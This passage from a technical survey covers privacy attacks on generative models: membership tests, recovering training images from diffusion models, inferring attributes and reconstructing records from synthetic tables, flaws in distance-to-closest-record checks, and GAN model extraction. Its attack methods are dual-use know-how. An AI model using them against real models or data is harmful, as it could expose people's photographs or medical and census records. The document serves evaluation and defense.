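| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 7% |

Published experiments almost always use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the top row. The right row for a real case depends on other evidence about how likely membership was before the test. It was already likely if the picture comes from a photographer's website that is on the developer's list of download addresses, but unlikely if the picture is one of a million chosen at random from the web.

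A stricter threshold does not always make a positive result more reliable. The simple version of SecMI identified 9.1 percent of CIFAR-10 members at a 1 percent false positive rate, but only 0.66 percent at a 0.1 percent rate. Members were therefore about 9 times as likely as non-members to be flagged at the looser threshold, but under 7 times as likely at the stricter one.

A negative result is weak evidence that a candidate is not a member. If half the candidates are members and the 20 percent test does not flag one of them, that candidate still has a 45 percent chance of being a member.

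### Checklist for a credible test

1. List everything the attacker can submit, everything they receive, and any captions, base models or labeled examples they have.
2. If possible, split one pool of records at random before training. Keep all pictures of one person, and near-copies of one picture, in the same group.
3. Confirm that the model actually trained on every record labeled as a member.
4. Train a blind classifier on the two groups and report its true positive rate next to that of the membership test.
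5. Run the membership test on a model that saw neither group. It should do no better than guessing.
6. Choose the noise level, the threshold and any weights on separate records, before scoring the test records.
7. Report how many non-members lie behind the false positive rate. Lian and colleagues' smallest set had 417, so 1 percent means four pictures, and the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.4 percent. Measuring a rate of 0.1 percent with ten false positives takes 10,000 non-members.
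8. Use a model that resembles the real one in size, number of training images, passes through the data and random changes to the images during training.
9. Repeat the test without any information that a real attacker might lack, especially the original captions.
10. Estimate what share of the real candidates are members, and report how many accusations would be correct at that share.

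## Trying to recover training examples from a model

An attacker can only use a membership test on records they already have. Sun and colleagues suggested in 2021 that repeated tests might recover an entire training set, but they knew of no attack that had reconstructed training data from a deep generative model. Nobody can test every possible picture, so the attacker first needs good candidates. They can get these by generating pictures with the model, because a model that has memorized a picture will sometimes generate it.

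In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues used this idea to recover about a hundred photographs, logos and other pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Later papers usually cite the work as Carlini and colleagues.

### Generating and filtering

The attack has four steps:

1. Find the training images with the most near-duplicates, by comparing CLIP vectors instead of pixels, and take the captions of the top 350,000.
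2. Generate 500 images for each caption from different random noise, which makes 175 million images.
3. For each caption, look for a group of at least ten images in which every image is nearly identical to every other.
4. Compare the images in these groups with the training images.

The third step works because a prompt normally gives a different picture for each draw of noise. If many draws give the same picture, the model has probably memorized it. Pictures with the same gray background can look misleadingly similar on average, so Nasr and colleagues divided each image into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between matching tiles.

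They found 94 training images that met their definition of a copy, and 13 more by inspecting the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye. (The paper gives the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107.) The attack's ranking was precise enough that it could identify 50 memorized images with no false positives. Of the recovered images, 58 percent showed a recognizable person as the main subject, and 35 percent carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free use.

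Generating the images required only ordinary access to the model, but choosing the captions and confirming the matches used its public training set. Someone attacking a closed model would have to guess the captions. They could still find suspicious groups of images, but could confirm a match only if the original was available elsewhere.

### What counts as a copy

Nasr and colleagues count a training image $x$ as extracted if the attack produces an image $\hat x$ within a distance of 0.15, where

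$$\ell(x, \hat x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - \hat x_i)^2}$$

and $d$ is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. This definition is strict. When they asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model produced a recognizable portrait, but it was more than 0.3 away from every training image and did not count. Such a portrait can still harm someone's privacy.

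The same distance treats too many of the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10 as copies, because any two blue skies are close. Nasr and colleagues therefore divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. A generated car that is 0.07 from its nearest training image and 0.20 on average from the 50 nearest scores 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.7. A blue sky with distances of 0.06 and 0.08 scores 0.06 / 0.04 = 1.5, so it no longer looks like a copy.

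Somepalli and colleagues used a looser measure in their studies of copying. SSCD, a neural network trained to detect copied images, gives each pair of images a similarity score, and a score above 0.7 counts as a copy. SSCD can recognize a copy whose pixels have shifted, which the strict distance would miss, but it also counts pictures that differ in detail as copies. The threshold has a large effect on the count. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024) recovered 6 percent of a set of paintings at a threshold of 0.7 and 22 percent at 0.6. A count of extracted images therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the measure and the threshold.

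### What makes an example recoverable

Duplication is the best-supported cause. Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies among its 160 million training images. But the attack searched only among duplicated images, so this doesn't show that an image needs 100 copies to be extracted. In a separate test on a small model, Nasr and colleagues inserted images of pure noise into the training data and measured how strongly the model recognized them. Some reached the maximum score after being inserted only twice.

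According to Wu and colleagues, Somepalli and colleagues found that training captions also notably influence how likely a model is to reproduce an image. Stable Diffusion reproduced a training portrait of the author Ann Graham Lotz when prompted with her name alone, probably because it had seen few other pictures with that name, whereas it had seen many different pictures of Obama.

An attacker can sometimes recover an unusual image even if it appears only once in the training set. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 500 most unusual training images from Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, and recovered 3 that had no duplicates. The same method recovered none of Stable Diffusion's 10,000 most unusual training images. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller training set.

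Their other comparison of the two models is weaker because it compares the rate for Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated captions with an average over 350,000 captions for Stable Diffusion. They recovered 23 images from Imagen, a much higher rate than for Stable Diffusion.

### Diffusion models and GANs

Nasr and colleagues compared different kinds of model by generating about a million images from each of seven published models trained on CIFAR-10 and searching them for copies of training images.

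| Model | Kind | FID | Training images recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |

At the same image quality, the diffusion model reproduced twice as many training images as the best GAN. This fits how the models learn, since a GAN's generator never receives a training image directly. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that better models memorize more. That holds for the best and worst models in the table, but E2GAN leaked more training images than DiffBigGAN even though its own images were much worse.

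Some images seem easy for any model to memorize. Nasr and colleagues recovered 1,280 images from 16 diffusion models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and 361 from a StyleGAN. The two sets shared 244 images, though only about 10 would be expected by chance. Switching from a diffusion model to a GAN therefore reduces the number of exposed records but may not protect the most vulnerable ones.

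### Membership Guided Extraction

Generating at random wastes most of the computation. Mei and colleagues instead steer the model toward images that look like members, in an attack called Membership Guided Extraction (MGE). At selected denoising steps, they replace the predicted noise with

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - s\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \nabla_{x_t} \log \text{Sigmoid}\left(\frac{\tau - R}{\phi}\right)$$

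where $R$ is the PIA membership score of the model's current guess at the finished image, $\tau$ is the threshold and $s$ sets the strength of the steering.

PIA's usual yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient for steering because it jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. A sigmoid function makes the answer change smoothly with the score instead. With the best setting, $1/\phi = 15$, a score 0.1 below the threshold gives a membership value of 0.82, and a score 0.1 above it gives 0.18. The gradient then shows which small change to the noisy image would make it look more like a training image.

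To avoid crude pictures that merely fool the membership test, Mei and colleagues average the gradient over four altered versions of the guessed image: one with different colors, one resized, one shifted and one with a patch removed. A real training image should still pass that test after these changes. On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered 18 images without the alterations and 141 with all four.

The attack saves computation by branching. It runs the first 50 of 100 denoising steps once, makes four copies of the half-finished image, and completes each with different random noise. Four images then take 250 steps instead of 400, not counting the computation used for steering. Branching raised the number of recovered images from 73 to 141. Judging by the published rates, total running time fell by only about 13 percent, so most of the gain came from finding more images. With eight branches, the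 number of recovered images fell to 65.

The table compares MGE with generate-and-filter attacks that used two standard samplers. Each count comes from 131,072 generated images, or 250,000 for Stable Diffusion. ADM and EDM are two diffusion model designs.

| Model and data | MGE | Baseline, sampler with fresh noise | Baseline, sampler without fresh noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADM, CIFAR-10 | 141 | 55 | 26 |
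| ADM, CIFAR-100 | 358 | 129 | 52 |
| ADM, Tiny-ImageNet | 163 | 41 | 24 |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 46 | 22 | 17 |
| EDM, animal faces (AFHQv2) | 123 | 17 | 27 |
| EDM, human faces (FFHQ) | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27 | 7 | 5 |

MGE recovered between 2 and 6 times as many different images as the better baseline. With steering by the membership score switched off and everything else unchanged, it recovered only 6 images from CIFAR-10, so its success clearly depends on that score. Steering with better membership tests also recovered more images. A simple loss test led to 33, SecMI to 70 and PIA to 141.

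Copies were so rare for the two face data sets that Mei and colleagues raised the limit on the calibrated distance from 0.9 to 1.3. A generated image could pass the first filter if its distance to the nearest training image was under 65 percent of its average distance to the 50 nearest, instead of 45 percent. They checked the matches by eye and applied the same limit to the baselines, so the comparison between attacks is fair, but the counts are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

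The attack is also sensitive to its steering strength. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 70 images with a strength of 60, 141 with 70 and 58 with 80. Random variation probably doesn't explain the peak, since three runs on CIFAR-100 with different random seeds recovered 346, 351 and 358 images. But an attacker without the training set can't count matches to tune the strength. A strength of 70 worked for all three ADM models, while Mei and colleagues used 20 for EDM.

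More computation brings diminishing returns because many of the results are duplicates. The 141 images from CIFAR-10 came with 1,094 duplicates, and generating eight times as many images produced only about five times as many distinct ones.

MGE normally requires the model's weights. A version that estimates the gradient from queries still recovered 118 of the 141 images, but like PIA, it needs noise predictions that ordinary image services do not offer.

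### Other ways to steer

SIDE addresses models that accept no prompts. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), it sorts generated images into clusters and uses the cluster labels as substitute prompts. Wei and colleagues write that a classifier that takes the noise level into account guides generation. Steering toward one cluster narrows the search to similar images, but a cluster label doesn't directly indicate whether an image was in the training set. When Mei and colleagues, who developed MGE, reran SIDE on the CIFAR-10 model, it recovered 96 images, compared with 141 for MGE. Their comparison covers only one data set.

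FineXtract, the attack by Wu and colleagues, targets models that someone has fine-tuned on a few pictures and published. The attacker usually has the original model as well, and the difference between the two reveals what the fine-tuning added. Wu and colleagues treat the fine-tuned model as a mixture of the original distribution and the distribution of the new pictures, with a weight $\lambda$ on the new pictures. Rearranging gives an estimate of the noise that a model of the new pictures alone would predict:

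$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} = \epsilon_{\text{tuned}} + (w - 1)(\epsilon_{\text{tuned}} - \epsilon_{\text{original}}), \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

For example, if the original model predicts 0.2 for one value, the fine-tuned model predicts 0.3 and $w$ is 3, the estimate is 0.5. The attack goes further in the direction that fine-tuning moved the model. If the caption is known, the attacker gives it to the fine-tuned model but not to the original. The attacker then generates 50 images for each expected training image, groups them by similarity and keeps the most central image of each group.

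Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on sets of 10 paintings or 4 to 6 pictures of an object. They also attacked ten real models from Hugging Face whose training pictures were public. Some used LoRA adapters, and the others used DreamBooth, which fine-tunes most of the network. The table shows the share of training pictures recovered. The baseline uses ordinary caption guidance, which amplifies the caption's effect, followed by the same grouping.

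| Fine-tuned model | FineXtract, similarity 0.7 | FineXtract, similarity 0.6 | Baseline, similarity 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paintings, DreamBooth | 6% | 22% | 11% |
| Paintings, LoRA | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Objects, DreamBooth | 25% | 45% | 36% |
| Objects, LoRA | 4% | 18% | 5% |
| Hugging Face, DreamBooth | 13% | 38% | 20% |
| Hugging Face, LoRA | 2% | 11% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues report recovering about 20 percent of the training images in most cases, but that figure fits only the looser threshold. Even so, the attack needs a few hundred generated images instead of millions, and it works on models that people have published. Publishing a model fine-tuned on private photographs therefore risks exposing the photographs. LoRA reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and larger training sets make extraction harder. In a smaller test on paintings, two methods that randomly alter the training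 images cut the recovered share from 35 percent to 8 and 3 percent, but they left the images the model generated largely unusable.

### Starting from part of a picture

An attacker who has part of a picture can try to recover the rest. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images, asked a diffusion model to fill in each one 5,000 times, and kept the ten completions that scored highest on a membership test. These completions were substantially closer to the original when the image had been in the training set.

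Image autoregressive models are especially suited to this approach because they represent a picture as a sequence of tokens and predict later tokens from earlier ones, much as a language model continues a sentence. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) ran every ImageNet training image through three such models and selected, for each model, the five images in each class that it predicted most accurately. They then gave each model the beginning of each of its 5,000 selected images and let it generate the rest.

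At an SSCD similarity threshold of 0.75, the largest model, VAR-d30, reproduced 698 training images, while RAR-XXL reproduced 36 and MAR-H reproduced 5. Smaller versions of these models reproduced none. MAR-H may have leaked the fewest images because it generates its tokens with a small diffusion module.

Kowalczuk and colleagues compare their 5,000 generations with the 175 million that Nasr and colleagues needed. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the attack by Kowalczuk and colleagues uses the complete training images to choose its targets and then gives the model part of each one. Nasr and colleagues define an extraction attack as one that does not receive the image it is trying to recover. The experiment shows that the model stores the images, but not that someone without them could retrieve them. A photographer could still use the method to check whether a model stores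 their own pictures.

### What a recovery rate means

The attack on Stable Diffusion recovered 94 distinct training images from 175 million generated images, or about one for every 1.9 million.

One recovered training image per 1.9 million generated is not a reliable estimate of how often a commercial service leaks training images. The researchers chose captions of duplicated images, which probably raises the rate above that of ordinary prompts. But the rate also counts each recovered image only once, however often the model reproduced it. The attack flagged a caption only if at least 10 of the 500 images generated from it (2%) were nearly identical, so a customer who types such a caption is far more likely to receive a copy than the average suggests.

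A commercial model may have different training data, prompt filters and output filters, so its rate could be higher or lower than the rate for Stable Diffusion 1.4. There is some evidence that commercial models memorize too. *GenAI Confessions* (2025), a paper on membership inference, uses a set of 10 images that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorized, but a rate can't be calculated from them without the number of attempts.

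### Removing duplicates and detecting memorized images

Developers often remove only images with identical web addresses and captions, which misses copies posted elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues recommend comparing the images themselves. When they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and retrained, the number of recovered images fell 23 percent, from 1,280 to 986. The size of the effect is uncertain because they describe retraining one model, while the original 1,280 came from 16 models. They expect deduplication to help more on large web data sets, where the recovered images had many more copies, but they did not test this.

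A model's owner can also use the search for near-identical outputs to detect memorization before release. The owner can run it on the captions of the most duplicated images, then remove those images and retrain, or block the captions. The search had high precision on Stable Diffusion, but the share of memorized images it finds is unknown, because it can find only images whose captions the owner tries. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* describes an attack by Webster that may take less computation, because it exploits what text-to-image models produce in a single denoising step and so avoids generating images on such a large scale.

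Blocking prompts or outputs protects a model only while it stays on the owner's servers. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker who has the weights can run the model without any defenses that act during generation.

Owners can also insert artificial images into the training data, as Nasr and colleagues did with noise, and check whether they can be detected from the trained model. This requires only one trained model and doesn't depend on guessing the right captions. But random noise doesn't resemble a patient's scan or a family photograph, so an owner worried about such pictures should insert artificial images that look like them, some once and some several times.

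## Testing released synthetic records for privacy leaks

An organization can keep its model private and publish only a table of generated records. The attacker then has the table and some facts about people who may be in the training data, but no model to query.

There is a good argument that such a table is safe. Traditional anonymization removes names and blurs some columns, but each row still describes a real person, and someone who knows enough about that person can find the row. A generated table has no such rows and shows only what patients are like in general, which is what the hospital meant to publish. The results for GANs support this argument, since attacks that compared records with generated samples did barely better than guessing once the training set had 8,192 patients. Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks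 against Synthetic Data*, quote the UK's Royal Society as arguing that with synthetic data "the anonymity of the original dataset is not compromised".

The weakness of the argument is that one person can change the general patterns, because they come from a finite list of people. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Adult, a set of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Only one person in it has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When CTGAN, a GAN for tables, was trained on data that included this person, the value appeared in 92 percent of the generated tables, but it never appeared when the training data left them out. The generated rows with that value were not the ones most similar to the person.

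An attacker who only looked for this value would have an AUC of about 0.96, slightly better than the 0.94 of the trained attack that Yao and colleagues used. But a real attacker would also need to know that nobody else who might be in the data was born in the Netherlands.

### Shadow training

Most leaks are less obvious than a unique country. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, let a classifier find them. To test whether a target record was in the training data, the attacker:

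1. collects reference records from a similar population;
2. draws many training sets from them and adds the target to half of these sets;
3. trains a generator on each set, called a shadow model, and generates a table with it;
4. summarizes each table in numbers, such as averages, counts for each category and correlations between columns;
5. trains a classifier to tell from these numbers whether the target was in the training set;
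6. applies the classifier to the published table.

This attacker must know the training algorithm and have reference data, so Sun and colleagues would call them a "partial black-box" attacker. Annamalai and colleagues call the same attacker "black-box" and call an attacker who has only the table "no-box".

Stadler and colleagues tested five generators on the Adult dataset and Texas hospital records. According to Annamalai and colleagues' summary, four of the five outliers tested were vulnerable, while the fifth outlier and all five randomly chosen records were almost perfectly protected.

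Outliers are more exposed because they change the summary numbers more. Suppose 1,000 patients have an average hospital bill of $20,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000. Adding a patient with a $20,000 bill leaves the average unchanged, but adding one with a $3 million bill raises it by about $3,000. The average normally varies by only about $600 from one training set to another, so the classifier can detect the patient with the $3 million bill if the generator reproduces the average accurately.

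Whether it does so is hard to predict. One generator might cap extreme bills and hide the patient, while another might keep those bills. Even with the cap, the patient's rare diagnosis might affect a correlation that the attacker also measures. Unlike a hospital that deletes a column, one that trains a generator doesn't know which statistics will survive. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data offered no better balance of privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymization and had less predictable effects.

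### Records that are not outliers

Five random records are too few to show that ordinary people are safe. Yao and colleagues tested each of 1,000 training records from the Adult dataset with BayNet, a generator that models how columns depend on each other. Their attack also used shadow models, but its classifier used counts of the generated rows that matched the target on random subsets of columns. The attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of the records and at least 0.8 for 54.

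If a fifth of all records are at risk, a random sample of five will include none of them about a third of the time. The earlier result therefore does not rule out a substantial risk to ordinary records.

Testing every record takes a lot of computation because this attack needs new shadow models for each target. Yao and colleagues used 1,000 shadow models and another 1,000 for evaluation. For most of their experiments, they tested only the 100 records that a distance-based score ranked as most vulnerable. Selecting records by this score caught more of the vulnerable ones than random selection would have, but it still missed a significant share. An owner who can run only 100 tests should use some of them on randomly chosen records.

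### Guessing an unknown attribute

In attribute inference, the attacker already knows some facts about a person and wants to infer another, such as a diagnosis. In the attack by Stadler and colleagues, the attacker fits a regression model on the published table to predict the diagnosis from the other columns, then applies the model to the known facts about the person.

Correctly guessing a patient's diagnosis from the synthetic table does not prove that the table leaked anything about that patient. If the table shows that most heavy smokers over 70 have a lung disease, an insurer can guess the diagnosis of any such smoker, including one who has never been to the hospital. If an attacker is right 80 percent of the time when the patient's record was in the training data and 79 percent of the time when it was not, including the record adds only one percentage point to the attacker's accuracy.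 Annamalai and colleagues raise this objection to Stadler and colleagues' attribute attack, which could infer the attribute precisely even for people who were not in the data.

Attacks can also seem accurate just because one answer is common. Annamalai and colleagues cite work by Jayaraman and colleagues in which always guessing the most common value beat three leading attribute attacks.

An assessor should train the generator with and without the target record and report the difference. Small differences take many runs to detect reliably, about 25,000 with the record and as many without it for a one-point difference.

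The other 79 points can still harm the patient, but removing the patient's record would not prevent this. The hospital would have to hide the relation between smoking and lung disease, which may be why researchers want the table. Testing the generator cannot determine whether the hospital should publish that finding.

### Reconstructing a whole column

Annamalai and colleagues designed a test in which ordinary statistical learning cannot help the attacker. Before training, they replace the target's secret attribute with the result of a coin flip. The attacker receives the generated table and everyone's real data except the secret column. Without a leak, no attacker can guess the coin flip correctly more than half the time.

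Their attack combines many group statistics. For example, the attacker might look up what share of married, employed people in the generated table are women. If the share is 30 percent and the real data has 40 married, employed people, about 12 of them should be women. The attacker does this for many groups and looks for the secret values that fit all the estimates best:

$$\min_{t} \sum_{j} \left| \hat r_j - Q_j(X, t) \right| \quad \text{with } 0 \le t_i \le 1$$

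Here $X$ is the set of known columns, $t_i$ the guess for person $i$, $\hat r_j$ the estimate for group $j$, and $Q_j(X, t)$ the value for that group if the guesses were correct. Rounding each $t_i$ to 0 or 1 gives the answer.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have the secret values 0, 1 and 1. The generated table yields slightly inaccurate totals: 0.9 for Ann and Ben, 1.8 for Ben and Cleo, and 1.1 for Ann and Cleo. The first total alone does not show whether Ann or Ben has the value 1, but the only numbers that fit all three totals are 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0, which round to the secret values.

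The attack needs only a table whose statistics are accurate enough, and users want accurate statistics too. It does not rely on outliers or on the generator copying rows.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on samples of 1,000 records from a US census survey, where the secret attribute was a person's sex, and from a log of fire department calls. The table shows the attack's accuracy against RAP, a method that adjusts synthetic data until chosen statistics match those of the real data. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

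| Generated rows published | Census survey | Fire department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

Accuracy rises with the number of rows because random variation in the statistics averages out. An owner should therefore test the largest table they might release. Several small tables from the same generator count as one large table, since an attacker can combine them. The bottom row describes an unusual release, a million generated rows from 1,000 people, but accuracy is above 70 percent even when the real and generated tables are the same size.

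The attack did no better than guessing against CTGAN, the only deep generative model in the study, but CTGAN's statistics were too inaccurate to reveal much. Their error was too high at every table size to meet the study's threshold for useful data. The 500 runs used to measure the attack's accuracy were also too few to reliably detect a leak of two or three percentage points. A deep generative model that matched the real statistics as closely as RAP might well be vulnerable, but the study did not test one.

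The attack's strongest assumption is that the attacker has the known columns for everyone in the data, so an acquaintance who knows only one patient's age and postcode can't run it. Annamalai and colleagues answer that an attacker can have this information when an institution publishes several versions of the same data. Their example is a US survey that the Census Bureau released both as individual records and as synthetic data combined with tax records. The owner should compare a planned table with everything already published from the same source.

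### Facts about the whole training set

Property inference targets a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of a bank's customers with high incomes. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple black-box version. The attacker collects generated samples, labels each one with a classifier, and calculates the share with each label. If the published table already has a column for the attribute, the attacker doesn't need the classifier.

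In the partial black-box version, the attacker can also choose the latent codes. They train shadow GANs on data with known shares, then search for a set of codes whose outputs give the correct share for every shadow GAN. This requires access to the generator, so it does not work on a published table.

The results below are average errors in percentage points. Zhou and colleagues attacked 40 GANs for each task, with true shares of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 percent.

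| Share to infer | Random samples (20,000) | Chosen latent codes (100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men among celebrity faces | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Young people among Asian faces | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| High incomes in US census records | 2.9 | 4.5 |

An attacker with no information who always answered 50 percent would be off by 12 points on average. The results for age are only slightly better than this, but the results for income and for random samples of celebrity faces are much better.

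Part of the poor result came from the age classifier, which was only about 80 percent accurate. If it made errors equally often in both directions, a true share of 30 percent would be measured as 38 percent. An attacker who knows the error rate can correct for this, so the published errors may understate the risk.

Whether a successful attack is harmful depends on what the owner wanted to keep secret. A hospital that publishes a table to show how common a disease is wants readers to learn the accurate proportion, but a bank may consider the same kind of figure a trade secret. Auditors can also use the attack to check a training set for bias.

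Zhou and colleagues also used the inferred share of men in the training data to improve membership inference, raising the AUC on celebrity faces from 0.52 to 0.61. If a training set is mostly male, a man is more likely to be in it, and the attacker can adjust their guess. But the attacker learns little about the individual record this way, and the adjustment helps only if members and non-members differ in their share of men.

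### The common similarity test

Many owners measure how similar the generated rows are to the real ones instead of running these attacks. They usually use the distance to the closest record (DCR), which is the distance from each generated row to the most similar training record.

A small distance means little by itself, since a generated healthy 30-year-old will resemble many real people. Owners therefore compare it with the distances for real records that the generator has not seen:

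1. Split the real data into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train the generator on the training set only and generate a table.
3. Find the distance from each generated row to its closest training record.
4. Do the same for each held-out record.
5. Compare the 5th percentile of the two lists. The table passes if the generated rows are at least as far from the training data as the held-out records are.

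*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes percentile comparisons as common in practice, though the formula varies. Some owners also count exact matches or compare the distances to the closest and second-closest records.

*Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) explains that distance to closest record (DCR) is meant to catch a generator that slightly changes training records and presents them as new. The version that compares 5th percentiles can miss these copies. Suppose a synthetic table of 1,000 rows contains 40 near-copies of real patients that differ only by a year of age. The table passes if the other 960 rows are all slightly farther from the training data than the closest 5 percent of held-out records are, because the 5th percentile is about the 50th smallest distance, which doesn't belong to a copy. Counting exact matches doesn't catch the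 copies either, because the ages differ.

### Unsafe tables that pass

Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 tables with three older generators, including CTGAN and BayNet, on three data sets. They applied DCR and two related tests to each table. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and data set, every table passed all three tests. The highest failure rate was 12 percent, for BayNet on the UK census.

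In most of the nine combinations, the shadow-model attack still reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant share of the 100 selected records, and at least 0.8 for some. For BayNet on the UK census, the attack worked as well on the tables that passed as on all tables, so the tests did not separate safe tables from unsafe ones. For BayNet on Adult, every table still passed when Yao and colleagues replaced the 5th percentile with any other percentile up to the 10th.

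A distance adds up the differences in all 15 columns, so one revealing value, such as the Dutch-born person's country of birth, hardly affects it. An owner could add a check for unique values, but Yao and colleagues point out that leaks can also come from combinations of columns, and each kind would need its own check. A trained attack can find combinations that nobody thought to check.

They also tested two diffusion models, TabDDPM for single tables and ClavaDDPM for several linked tables. All 20 generated data sets passed the DCR test. An attack that used only the generated data, and was trained with 20 shadow models, identified more than 5 percent of members without a false positive for most of these data sets, and more than 10 percent for some. Each test had 200 members and 200 non-members, so guessing would identify about 0.5 percent. The real false positive rate may be above zero,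 because 200 non-members are too few to rule out a rate of 1 percent.

Researchers also compare the privacy of generators by the average DCR of their output. Yao and colleagues found no clear relation between this average and the success of attacks. The evidence from the diffusion models is limited, since each correlation comes from ten data sets. For TabDDPM and the attack on generated data, the correlation was 0.47, which would mean that tables farther from the training data leaked more, but this could easily be chance. The evidence from BayNet on Adult is stronger, with the attack's AUC ranging from about 0.5 to 1 regardless of the average DCR.

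### The case for similarity tests

*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes and justifies a version of the test. For each generated row, the owner checks whether the closest real record is in the training set or in a held-out set of the same size. If about half of the rows are closer to the training set, the two sets appear interchangeable, as they should be if the generator learned only general patterns.

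The paper also argues that owners should not delete generated rows that exactly match a real record. Even a generator that was never trained on the real data will eventually produce every possible record by chance. If the owner deletes the matches, a large synthetic table will have conspicuous gaps, and each gap reveals that a record with those values was in the training set.

The held-out comparison is also much better than a fixed distance limit because it accounts for how similar real people are to each other. It takes less computation too, since the owner trains one generator instead of thousands. But it can show only that the two sets are interchangeable on average. In a table of 1,000 rows with 40 near-copies and no other leak, about 52 percent of the rows would be closer to the training set, which is within normal random variation. The paper predates Yao and colleagues' experiments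 and does not address their finding that individual records can leak without being close to any generated row.

Owners can still use the test to reject a table, because a table that fails probably contains near-copies of the training data. They should not treat a pass as evidence that the table is anonymous. They should also be careful about who can run the test, because Yao and colleagues cite an attack by Ganev and De Cristofaro in which an outsider reconstructed entire training records by repeatedly generating data and looking at the similarity scores.

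### Recent tests of diffusion models for tables

*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (2026) describes a contest in attacking diffusion models that generate tables. According to the paper, researchers had previously used membership attacks mainly on diffusion models for images, and had relied on distance to closest record (DCR) for tables. Yao and colleagues took the attack they used against TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM from this contest.

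*FERMI* (2026) compares three such models. TabDDPM was the most vulnerable on all three data sets. TabDDPM and TabDiff, which add noise directly to the table's values, leaked considerably more than TabSyn, which first compresses each record into a latent code. This gives a hospital some reason to prefer TabSyn, but the comparison relies on one kind of attack, and another might exploit the latent codes better.

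*FERMI* also considers records spread over linked tables, such as a bank's customers and their transactions. The attacker learns from linked data how the tables relate, then uses this knowledge to attack a model trained on only one of them. An owner who publishes a single table should therefore assume that an attacker may have information from related tables. However, the attackers in this study had access to the trained model, so the ranking of the three designs may not hold for someone who has only the published file.

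## Testing whether a model can be copied

Someone can also copy a model by training a new one on the original's samples. A competitor can buy images through a company's interface, train its own model on them and then stop paying for each image.

*Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hu and Pang, 2021) distinguishes two goals of model extraction. In accuracy extraction, the attacker wants a model whose images have the same distribution as the target's images. In fidelity extraction, the attacker wants the model's images to match the distribution of the target's training data, which the target only approximates. Accuracy extraction is enough to compete with the service, while fidelity extraction also gives the attacker a substitute for the training data.

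The terms "fidelity extraction" and "accuracy extraction" are easy to confuse because they mean something different for classifiers than for generative models. For a classifier, fidelity extraction means reproducing the target's answers, including its mistakes, and accuracy extraction means giving correct answers on test data.

### The Fréchet inception distance

Hu and Pang measure both aims with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. The tester runs every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 features per image. For each set, the tester then calculates the features' mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance is

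$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Hu and Pang's printed formula lacks the square on the first term, so anyone implementing it should add the square.

Suppose there is only one feature, with the same variance in every set of images. Its mean is 0 for the real images, 2 for the target's images and 3 for the copy's. The FID is 4 between the target and real images, 1 between the copy and the target, and 9 between the copy and real images. The copy is close to the target but models real images less well than the target does, because it repeats the target's error and adds its own in the same direction.

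Two batches of images from the same generator have an FID slightly above 0, because each is a finite sample. A tester should measure this value first, since we can't expect a copy to score lower.

### Copying from generated images alone

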